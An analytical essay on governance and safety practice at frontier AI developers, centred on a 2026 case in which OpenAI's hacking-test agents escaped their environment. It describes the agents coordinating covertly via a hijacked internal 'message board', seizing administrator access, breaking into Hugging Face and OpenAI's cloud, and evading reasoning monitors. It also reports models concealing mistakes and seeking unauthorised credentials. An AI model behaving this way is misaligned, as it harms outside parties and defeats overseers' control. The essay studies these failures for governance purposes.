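# How organisational structure and standardisation affect safety practice at frontier AI developers

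## The three conditions and how a frontier AI developer is organised

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Their models write software, find security flaws and help with scientific research. These abilities could cause serious harm if people misuse them or if a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. The companies make most of the decisions that affect this risk internally, including when to test a model, which results count as worrying, whether staff may use it and whether to release it to the public.

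Corporate governance covers how a company divides such decisions among its people and how others can challenge them. It matters even when everyone means well, because the chief executive of a large company cannot know everything that happens there, and a regulator knows even less. A manager with a launch deadline may also have interests that differ from the company's, let alone the public's.

Three conditions make this work harder for frontier developers than for older dangerous industries. The severe risks arise at the research frontier, which changes within months. The companies have kept their start-up cultures, which favour invention over careful action. The field is also immature. It lacks standard frameworks for assessing risk, and until recently it had little regulation to supply them.

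### Accountability, oversight and the tools of safety management

Accountability means that a particular person must explain a decision and bear the consequences if it was bad. In British banking, for example, the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally answerable for a bank's important functions. Oversight means that someone other than the decision-maker can see a decision, question it and stop it if necessary. A board committee that can block a model's release exercises oversight, but one that reads about the release a month later exercises very little. A company can have accountability without oversight, as when a chief executive approves every release alone. It can also have a large committee that reviews everything while no single member answers for the result.

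The best-known safety document at a frontier developer is its safety framework, where the company publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards once a model reaches them. A company might set a threshold at the point where a model gives a person with basic training substantial help in making a known pathogen. It could then release a model past that point only with filters that block such help and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

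A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a developer wants its own engineers to work with a new coding model. The case might argue that the model cannot do serious damage from inside the company network because it cannot reach outside systems, and because a monitor would catch it in time if it tried. Engineers would support the first claim with the results of deliberate attempts to break out. They would support the second by planting bad behaviour and counting how often the monitor raised an alarm. Setting out the argument in steps lets a sceptical reader see which one to challenge. The same argument would not cover release to the public, because outside users bring their own tools and purposes.

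Safety management systems are broader than safety frameworks, which deal with a handful of dangerous capabilities. They are company-wide sets of duties and procedures for finding hazards, reducing them, checking the result and learning from incidents. At an airline, for example, a pilot might report nearly pressing the wrong one of two similar switches. The safety office investigates, the airline changes the checklist, and analysts watch later reports to see whether the near-misses stop. At an AI developer, the system would cover dangerous capabilities and also problems such as a contractor with too much access or an alert that nobody read.

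Many industries assign these duties through the three lines of defence, a division between those who take risks, those who oversee risk, and auditors independent of both. At an AI company, the researchers who train a model would run the basic checks on it. A separate risk team would set limits and challenge the researchers' results. Internal audit, which reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks, would then examine whether both groups' controls work. The risk team should notice if a researcher skips a test, and the auditors should notice if the risk team habitually lets this pass.

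### How each condition could weaken safety

Fast-moving research makes rules go out of date. For example, a test of hacking ability designed for a model that answers one question at a time gives little information about a model that works for hours alongside copies of itself. The company can still run the old test and record a pass, but that pass is weaker evidence of safety than it was. Regular revision is the obvious remedy, but the managers who find a rule inconvenient are often the ones who decide that it is obsolete, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a revision corrects the rule or weakens it.

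Some hazards at the frontier are old, however. *OpenAI内部动荡加剧*, an article by 龙玥 relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that in the summer of 2026 one of OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during an internal test of the model's hacking abilities. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in its share prospectus. Models able to do this are recent, but keeping an untrusted program inside a test network is an old problem in computer security, with well-known methods. Rapid change is therefore a better explanation for a capability test that lags behind the models than for a failure of containment.

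Start-up culture affects safety practice differently, through overlapping roles and informal sign-offs. In a company of twenty people, the person who trains a model may also test it, judge the results and write the public account of them. This does little harm while everyone can see what everyone else is doing. As the company grows and the stakes rise, the same arrangement leaves nobody whose job is to disagree. Informal sign-offs also leave few records, which makes it easier for the normalisation of deviance to set in, where repeated departures from a rule come to seem acceptable because nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, a team might release a model with one test unfinished, see no ill effect and leave out two tests the next time. Without a written history, no one can show how far practice has slipped.

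There are also good safety arguments for small, less formal organisations. A small team decides quickly, and an engineer who finds a flaw may be able to fix it the same afternoon without waiting for committee approval. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a general argument for small teams in 2024, after the company deliberately slowed its hiring. "Talent density beats talent mass", he said, as quoted by Contrary Research. He was talking about the quality of recruits, so the remark supports the safety argument only in part. Shared purpose can also act as a check. Nolan noted that Anthropic had warned investors that employees, many of whom joined for its safety mission, might leave if they felt the company was not living up to it. Formal controls can also fail. Banks and other firms with excellent written procedures have suffered major incidents because their staff treated the procedures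 as boxes to tick.

Fast decisions are most useful once somebody has spotted a danger. Spotting it is harder, and a second person with different incentives helps more with that than speed does. The speed that lets a team halt a training run in an afternoon also lets it approve a release just as quickly.

Without common standards, journalists, investors and legislators can check whether a company followed its own safety framework, but they have no accepted way to measure whether that framework is adequate. Two companies can each follow their own framework faithfully while one treats as routine what the other treats as an emergency. Within a company, an employee who thinks a launch is unsafe can appeal only to a document that the employer wrote and can amend. In other industries, regulators or self-regulatory bodies have provided common standards. A self-regulatory body is funded by an industry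 and sets and enforces rules for its members, with or without government supervision.

Setting standards too early can also entrench bad practice. For example, a rule might require tests for dangerous capabilities before public release but not at earlier stages. Companies would then hire staff, buy tools and plan schedules around the release date. If the main danger later turned out to be what models do inside the company, everyone who had invested in the old rule would have a reason to resist changing it, and a company that met the rule could argue that it had taken due care.

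One option is to standardise what goes out of date slowly, such as who signs a decision, what goes on record and who hears about an incident, while leaving the content of the tests open to revision. This seems more promising for a young field, but it would let outsiders compare how companies reach their decisions but not how much risk they accept.

### Size, age and the concentration of decisions

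Frontier developers are no longer small, though people who describe them as start-ups often say they are. Around the end of 2023, when that description was fair, Anthropic had 300 employees, up from 85 at the start of the year, and OpenAI had 770, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had 5,300, Nolan reported. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026), citing the *Financial Times*.

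The companies' market values have grown even faster. In late 2026, OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors had wired $11 billion by 6 November, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). The round was still open on 1 December, and OpenAI had by then given up an earlier aim of at least $1.4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and press reports before the listing put its target valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, according to Nolan.

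"Small" is now true only relative to the scale of the business. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million, close behind Nvidia's $7.2 million. Relatively few people therefore make decisions that reach a very large number of customers. But a company with more than five thousand employees can no longer cite a lack of staff as a reason for not having a risk department and an audit team.

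The word also tends to cover three other traits with separate effects, one of which is age. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and most of its staff joined much later. Contrary Research put Anthropic's 2025 headcount at 1,097, so at least about four in five of the people there in September 2026 had joined since that count. When a company hires that fast, habits that a founding team passes on by word of mouth are lost unless somebody writes them down.

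Informality is another condition, and growth does not remove it. OpenAI went through close to five reorganisations in the first seven and a half months of 2026, and several executives moved into new or loosely defined posts shortly before they left, according to 龙玥. In late July the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the changes integrated safety more deeply into model development. They may have, but each reorganisation means settling again who is responsible for each risk, and a large company can lose track of this more easily than a small one.

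A few people can also keep control of decisions in a company with many employees. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reported in August, citing *The Verge*, that Brockman's responsibilities at OpenAI grew with each executive departure. Anthropic's legal structure concentrates control by design. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a single share held by the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust elects a majority of the board. Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026) explains that the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, which allows it to opt out of some board independence requirements.

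Whether such concentration harms safety depends on who holds the power and how they use it. Founders with a secure majority can refuse a profitable but dangerous release without fear of a shareholder revolt, but few people could stop them from approving one.

### A model's path from training to release

The effect of these arrangements is easiest to see by following a single model. Details vary between companies, but the usual sequence is similar.

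Development of a frontier model begins when research leaders propose committing computing power to a training run. The chief executive or a close deputy approves it, largely on grounds of cost and expected performance. The board may see the run as a line in a budget. During training, which can last months, the research team saves intermediate versions and measures what they can do. A safety team, usually on the same payroll and sometimes under the same manager, runs early tests for dangerous capabilities such as hacking or help with biological weapons. At this stage few people outside the company know the model exists.

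The next step is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use a model before or without its public release. Engineers want the new model early because it helps them write code and run experiments. Giving them access can look like a technical convenience, and early safety frameworks focused on public release, so this step has often been reviewed less thoroughly. Yet a model in internal use may have access to the company's source code and computing clusters, which no customer would get. The break-ins during security tests at OpenAI and Anthropic did not involve a public release.

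As launch approaches, the safety team runs its full set of tests and compares the results with the thresholds in the company's framework. Outside evaluators may also get access, commonly for a limited time and through a restricted connection. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, would see far more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read commentary on AI, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic is prepared to accept such evaluators.

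The test results then go to a group of senior staff who advise on whether the safeguards are good enough. These advisers need to understand the model and be free to say no, but it is hard to find both qualities in one person. The researchers' colleagues know where the tests are weak but may hold shares whose value depends on the launch, while outsiders have less to lose but may not know which questions to ask. A mixed group can meet both needs if the outsiders see the underlying results and not only a summary. When the group meets matters as much as who is in it. If it first meets a week before launch, the company has already booked the announcement and promised the model to customers, so acting on an objection would be very expensive.

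The chief executive, or an executive they have delegated to, normally makes the final decision. After release, other teams watch for misuse and for behaviour that the tests missed, and someone has to judge whether an incident is serious enough to restrict or withdraw the model.

The board knows mostly what managers tell it about all this. Often that is a summary written after the advisers have agreed on a recommendation, and it leaves out their disagreements. Directors who see only the conclusion may have the formal power to overrule it but no reason to think they should. Receiving the dissenting views, unfinished tests and near-misses as well lets them question the decision while it is still open. If the board's review begins only at release, staff may already have been using the model for weeks.

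## The Hugging Face incident at OpenAI: how warnings were handled

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble at least three times before the break-in (in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July), but nobody connected these observations in time, and the tests went ahead.

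Most of what outsiders know about these warnings comes from OpenAI. On 26 August it published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI chose what to include in both, though they are detailed and in places self-critical. The outside researchers it invited in did not examine how its staff had handled the warnings.

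The agents were AI models that used software tools autonomously. The test, called ExploitGym, measured whether they could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI calls this the "message board". Most of the agents in the break-in ran on a research model that only a few staff used and OpenAI did not intend to release.

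### Three warnings before the break-in

As far as OpenAI has disclosed, an internal team was the first to notice anything, in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. OpenAI did not name the team in its August accounts or say whom the team told. The researchers running the models could presumably have paused them while someone repaired the shared service. The news evidently did not spread widely, because the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board.

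OpenAI's explanation is that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. This is believable for the messages, because the agents left them using login details OpenAI had given them, and a note asking other agents for a missing file does not look like a dangerous capability. Unauthorised internet access is harder to excuse, since any security department would recognise it as a breach.

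OpenAI had a written procedure for incidents. On 28 May, within days of the team's observation, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework describes OpenAI's practices, covers models under the EU's AI Act, and has a section on detecting, sorting and responding to incidents. The procedure helps only if the person who sees something odd thinks of it as an incident.

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before, and they kept using it until 4 July.

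This was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in. Security staff had the important facts two weeks beforehand and could have asked colleagues to halt a particular test. OpenAI gave no reason for the advice in its technical report. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so a responder who learns that an alarm comes from such a test has an innocent explanation for it, even if the agents are attacking something outside the test.

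The on-call staff may also have lacked a clear rule for when to stop a run. OpenAI later promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that the old ones were vague. Without a clear rule, someone who stops a run has to justify the lost work to colleagues, while someone who lets it continue has to explain that decision only if the run goes wrong.

Late on 4 July, the agents used the shared service so heavily that it went down. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other evidence that agents had taken over the service. They took it offline the same day, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route they knew about. On 6 July they reported the flaw to the software's vendor. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

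The repair was quick and competent, but it only fixed a software fault. The models that had found the fault were still trying to get around their restrictions, and the restart gave them another opportunity. The leaders responsible for incident detection and response could have kept the tests off for longer. According to OpenAI's technical report, they did not know about the message board or how much communication between agents mattered, although responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the board, and agents set up a new one on 8 July.

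The published facts fit the normalisation of deviance only loosely. Staff saw the same rule-breaking more than once and work continued each time, but there is no sign that the team in May, the on-call staff in June and the leaders in July ever told each other what they had seen. Each group may have believed that it was looking at something new and fairly small. A shared record of incidents, and a person whose job is to read it, would fix that.

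### The break-in and the week after it

The agents regained access to the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

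Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI still did not know that its agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials connected to the shared service. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. The same day, they gained administrator control of part of its cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the security monitoring tool, Sabin reported. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. The responders contacted Hugging Face, whose investigators had found traces leading to OpenAI. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

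OpenAI therefore took nine days after the intrusion to recognise its part in it, and the alarm that led to this recognition concerned its own network. Someone who knew about both the June alert and the July outage would have had good reason to check the company's agents as soon as Hugging Face announced a breach. OpenAI has not identified anyone who knew about both and could have made the connection.

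Stopping everything took even longer. OpenAI reported shutting down all work involving the main model's family by 23 July, and it stopped training and use of the model at issue on 25 July. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version that was still running at a low level. A large research organisation runs many copies and variants of its models, and the late discovery suggests that nobody had a complete list of them.

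OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how far staff were at fault. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its shorter account, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have" and acknowledged that weaknesses in escalation had contributed to the incident.

OpenAI also gave a technical reason for the delay. The company often uses automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating or deception, but these monitors did not cover the tests. They had mostly covered coding by OpenAI's staff and many of its training runs. OpenAI estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

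That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to detect this type of behaviour after studying the incident. Missing alarms were also only part of the problem. When an alarm sounded on 27 June, people investigated it, found the message board and let the run continue. Better monitoring would have produced more and earlier warnings, but people would still have had to act on them.

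### Pressure to move quickly

In OpenAI's own accounts, the only people who knew of the warnings were a research team, the on-call responders and the leaders of incident response. However, the *New York Times* reported on 29 September 2026 that two employees had warned executives months earlier and had been told that the tests had to proceed quickly. *WIRED* had reported in August on pressure inside the company to ship.

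If the *New York Times* account is right, better channels for reporting concerns would have solved only part of the problem. Such channels can bring a concern to someone with the authority to stop work, but this does not help if that person puts the schedule first. In that case, the company needs someone who can stop the work and is not responsible for meeting the schedule.

OpenAI has stressed other causes. In mid-September, Kai Chen, a research lead on the OpenAI team that works on making models behave as intended, described to Axios a combination of models that had improved faster than the company expected and internal practices that it could change (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI also told Axios that it had lacked sufficient security controls to catch such behaviour.

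The published timeline is consistent with haste but does not prove that haste was the cause. Staff let a run continue after a security alert, and they restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. They might have made the same choices even with plenty of time if they thought that the message board was harmless and that they had closed the only way out. Minutes or messages from 27 June and from the decision to restart would help to settle this, but OpenAI has not published any.

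Rapid technical change also explains only part of this case. Hundreds of agents cooperating across separate tests was new, and staff could reasonably have failed to foresee it, but by 27 June responders had already seen agents communicating. Fried and Sabin also noted that many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Informality about who makes decisions and who must be told of a problem seems to explain more of this case than the pace of research does.

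### An outside investigation on OpenAI's terms

After the incident, OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers and check its key findings. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations that study dangerous behaviour by AI systems, to examine what the agents had done and why.

METR sent Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk to OpenAI, and Redwood sent Ryan Greenblatt. The three spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit but asked them back twice to deal with gaps they had pointed out. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

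OpenAI studied the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the first date because a model first gained administrator access to the shared service that day, and the last because it was the day of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These limits are sensible for a study of the attack, but they exclude the team's observation in late May and the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents' work.

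The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents, and OpenAI added one about whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. All seven concerned the models, their instructions and their actions. The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. The June alert and the July outage fell within the period under investigation, but the investigators had no mandate to ask why staff had responded as they did.

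On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the group's understanding "shifted greatly" once it had the fuller data. If the work had ended after two days as planned, the published findings might have been misleading.

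Even with the fuller data, the investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems directly. They also had far more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, for much of the analysis. METR acknowledged that this model made errors, tended to interpret the behaviour of the agents it was studying charitably, and might conceivably have misled the investigators.

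OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR used this exception to describe the terms in detail, and it stated that the report noted any other removals that were important to its conclusions. METR also disclosed that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It wrote that this had affected some of its decisions in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stood by its conclusions.

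OpenAI deserves some credit for working with outsiders. It invited them while its own inquiry was still under way, gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and let them interview nine of its researchers in some depth. When they complained about incomplete data, it provided more. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. METR's findings were embarrassing for OpenAI, and the public would have learned much less about the agents' behaviour without them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that METR's analysis was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own report was 37.

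Jackson and Ford also gave OpenAI credit for inviting investigators, but they thought the limits on the investigation exposed a deeper problem. A company with strong financial and institutional interests in the result had chosen who investigated it and what they saw, and it would decide what to do about the findings. Jackson and Ford accepted that there might be legitimate reasons for the limits, but they objected to OpenAI making that decision. Cotra similarly wrote that the world should not have to rely on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily.

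These views are compatible. The invitation was better than silence, and a company that gets only criticism for letting investigators in may refuse next time. But relying on invitations is also the weakness of a voluntary system, because investigators who need to be invited back have a reason to be gentle. The arrangement also left out the part of the incident that matters most for governance. METR could explain how the agents organised themselves, but nobody independent has explained why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue.

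The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wanted investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents. For more thorough work, METR suggested experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. Such access would help to explain the model, but an inquiry into the company would also need internal messages, interviews with the staff on duty and the authority to require both.

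Some public officials have such powers. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Sabin. European regulators later made inquiries. But state attorneys general mainly want to know whether a company broke the law, and people who fear prosecution have good reason to say little. Frontier AI has no specialist safety investigator with the narrower job of finding out what happened so that other companies could avoid it.

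### Pauses and stronger technical controls

OpenAI's most visible response was to pause some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. It announced the pause on 18 August, and Axios reported that it would last two weeks. The pause covered the latest models that OpenAI intended to release, and the company moved staff to security and safety work in the meantime. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

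A second stop came a month later, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*. The incident embarrassed OpenAI, which had spent the summer strengthening its containment. But it responded very differently than in June, when responders had evidence of a more serious problem and let a single test continue. This is the best evidence so far that OpenAI now handles warnings differently.

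However, OpenAI's executives chose when to begin and end both pauses, so neither was a lasting control. The pauses show that the company was willing to accept delays to its research while the incident was recent and regulators were watching, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do in an ordinary month with a competitor about to release a better model.

During these months OpenAI also rebuilt much of its research environment. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company now requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, a rule that would have covered the tests that led to the break-in.

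OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. It is better for a company to find such weaknesses through its own tests than to learn of them from a victim. The findings also suggest that OpenAI should expect some barriers to fail and be ready to stop a model quickly when they do.

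*Control Room* is OpenAI's central system for tracking models across its research infrastructure. It can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and OpenAI designed it to stop output if the system itself fails. Its list of running models should also prevent a repeat of July, when OpenAI found a forgotten version days after it thought it had shut everything down. But stopping a model faster would have made no difference in June, because responders investigated the alarm and advised against stopping.

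### Changes to who decides

The changes to OpenAI's structure mostly concern authority. The company promised to add a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing incident plan and to coordinate responses centrally. The procedure is meant to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause work, isolate a system or approve a restart. One of the behaviours named as a trigger is communication between agents that should be separate. Under such a rule, the team that noticed the message board in May would have had to report it.

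OpenAI now also expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to continue, which is an improvement on June. But the rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. The responders on 27 June understood where the activity came from and still saw no need to stop it. Someone with the same view could dismiss the next alarm well within 30 minutes.

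OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also needed attention. Much of it dated from December 2023, although the company had revised it in April 2025. It tied most safeguards to release. A model with "High" capability needed them before deployment, and only a model at the "Critical" level also needed them during development. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release could therefore be exempt from most of the framework's requirements unless somebody judged it to be Critical.

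In August, OpenAI conceded that these rules were out of date and began rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The value of the new rules will depend partly on who takes over the work of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI had reportedly disbanded weeks earlier.

By November, OpenAI had adopted a staged approach to address the gap before release. It now requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before the model reaches the public. This is a structural change because someone must approve each expansion in use. It would have had limited effect on the July incident, however, because the model that drove the attack was still in research and the problem arose during a test.

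Safety cases for training could cover that earlier stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigation. Researchers who wanted to restart after an outage like the one in July would, in principle, have to explain why the same models would not break out again. That would be hard to do without asking what the models had been doing, which might have revealed the message board.

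OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework for them. It acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. A less rigorous document could still be useful if a sceptical person has to accept it before work resumes, but it could easily become a formality if the team that wants to resume approves it.

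The company also set deadlines for telling the public about incidents. On 16 September, it disclosed six further cases, the earliest from the previous October. Models had, for example, concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use or uploaded files to public websites. Chen told Fried and Sabin that there was "currently no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards", so OpenAI was acting voluntarily.

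Under the new procedure, any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then review it. OpenAI says it will report cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, go on a slower track. Another Hugging Face incident would probably go on that track, so the firmest deadlines apply to the less serious cases. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but it has not committed to doing so.

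Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident and are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership. This lets people like the team in May raise a concern without depending on their immediate managers. It helps less when the concern has already reached executives, as in the case the *New York Times* described. An employee in that position would need a route to the board or to an outsider. The assessors whom OpenAI began to embed in November could provide one if employees can speak to them freely and the company cannot keep their findings from the board.

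## Who answers for safety at OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

The staff who handled the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in worked under several executives and committees with some responsibility for safety. OpenAI has repeatedly rearranged these roles and committees since 2023. Some could only advise on a model's release, while others could delay or stop it, at least formally. Their influence also depended on what they learned about a model and how early.

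### The board's dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the commercial company. Most directors had no financial stake in the business, and their main duty was to make sure advanced AI was safe (Salib, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, 2024). They had the legal power to stop a release, but OpenAI did not publish a procedure for reviewing dangerous models until the following month, so their clearest power was to replace the chief executive.

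The board could not uphold even its decision to remove Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Employees also had a financial interest, because the crisis put a planned sale of their shares in doubt. Altman came back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

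An independent review later attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be right, because directors who do not trust the person briefing them cannot judge whether a model is safe, even if no particular model caused the dispute.

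Dismissing a chief executive is also a poor substitute for holding back a single model. Employees and investors might well have accepted a month's delay to a launch, but they had a great deal to lose if the company fell apart.

### Superalignment and the promised computing power

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, which was a serious commitment because computing was the company's main expense.

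The team did research and had no formal role in release decisions, so it could not delay or stop a model. Its influence depended on its resources. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" for months and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team never received the compute OpenAI had promised. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after creating it.

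Salib argued that the departures showed OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. He reasoned that people who feared advanced AI would not give up one of the best places to study it unless they had lost faith in their employer. He doubted that the two leaders left because their team had become unnecessary, since both could easily have moved to other well-paid work at the company.

Resignations are good evidence that people have lost confidence, but weaker evidence of why. Leike's complaint about computing power is more useful because it concerns a specific, measurable promise. However, OpenAI had set no yearly amounts, and outsiders could not check what the team received. A board committee that received quarterly figures on the team's computing power could have asked about a shortfall long before the team's leaders resigned.

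### Preparedness and the week before GPT-4o

The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in late 2023, had a more direct connection to releases. The team could not block a launch itself, but the first version of the *Preparedness Framework* barred the company from releasing a model that still scored "High" in the team's tests after safeguards.

GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024, was an early trial of this system. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date first and that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week. The newspaper's sources said the company sent invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests but was not the best way to do them. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged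 that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Some of the safety work on GPT-4o took place outside that week. In its system card, the document that describes a model's risks and tests, OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside testers examined versions of the model from early March to late June. Together they spoke 45 languages. Some of this testing happened after the public had the model. METR and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, also did their work after OpenAI had released the text version.

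OpenAI rated GPT-4o's catastrophic risks as low or medium, so it probably could have released the model after a longer review. A worse result would have been harder to handle, because a team that finds something alarming on the fifth day of a seven-day test has little time to repeat the experiment. A good outcome after a rushed test can also start the normalisation of deviance. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. A spokesperson replied that the company's practices remained rigorous and suggested that such descriptions were unfair.

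The team's leadership also changed often. Aleksander Mądry, its first head, moved to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, but by April 2025 he had left to work as an intern on the company's healthcare projects. OpenAI said then that it had spread preparedness work across several teams. At the end of 2025, Altman was publicly looking for another head of preparedness. These changes don't prove that the tests got worse, but someone who runs a risk team for less than a year has little chance to notice if its standards are falling.

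### Who can advise and who can halt a release

In the same April 2025 statement, OpenAI said it had brought its safety governance together under the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI staff. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years, chaired the group, and its leaders were to rotate through one-year terms. According to Stokel-Walker, the group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The group can slow a launch by asking for more evidence, but only as long as Altman wants its approval.

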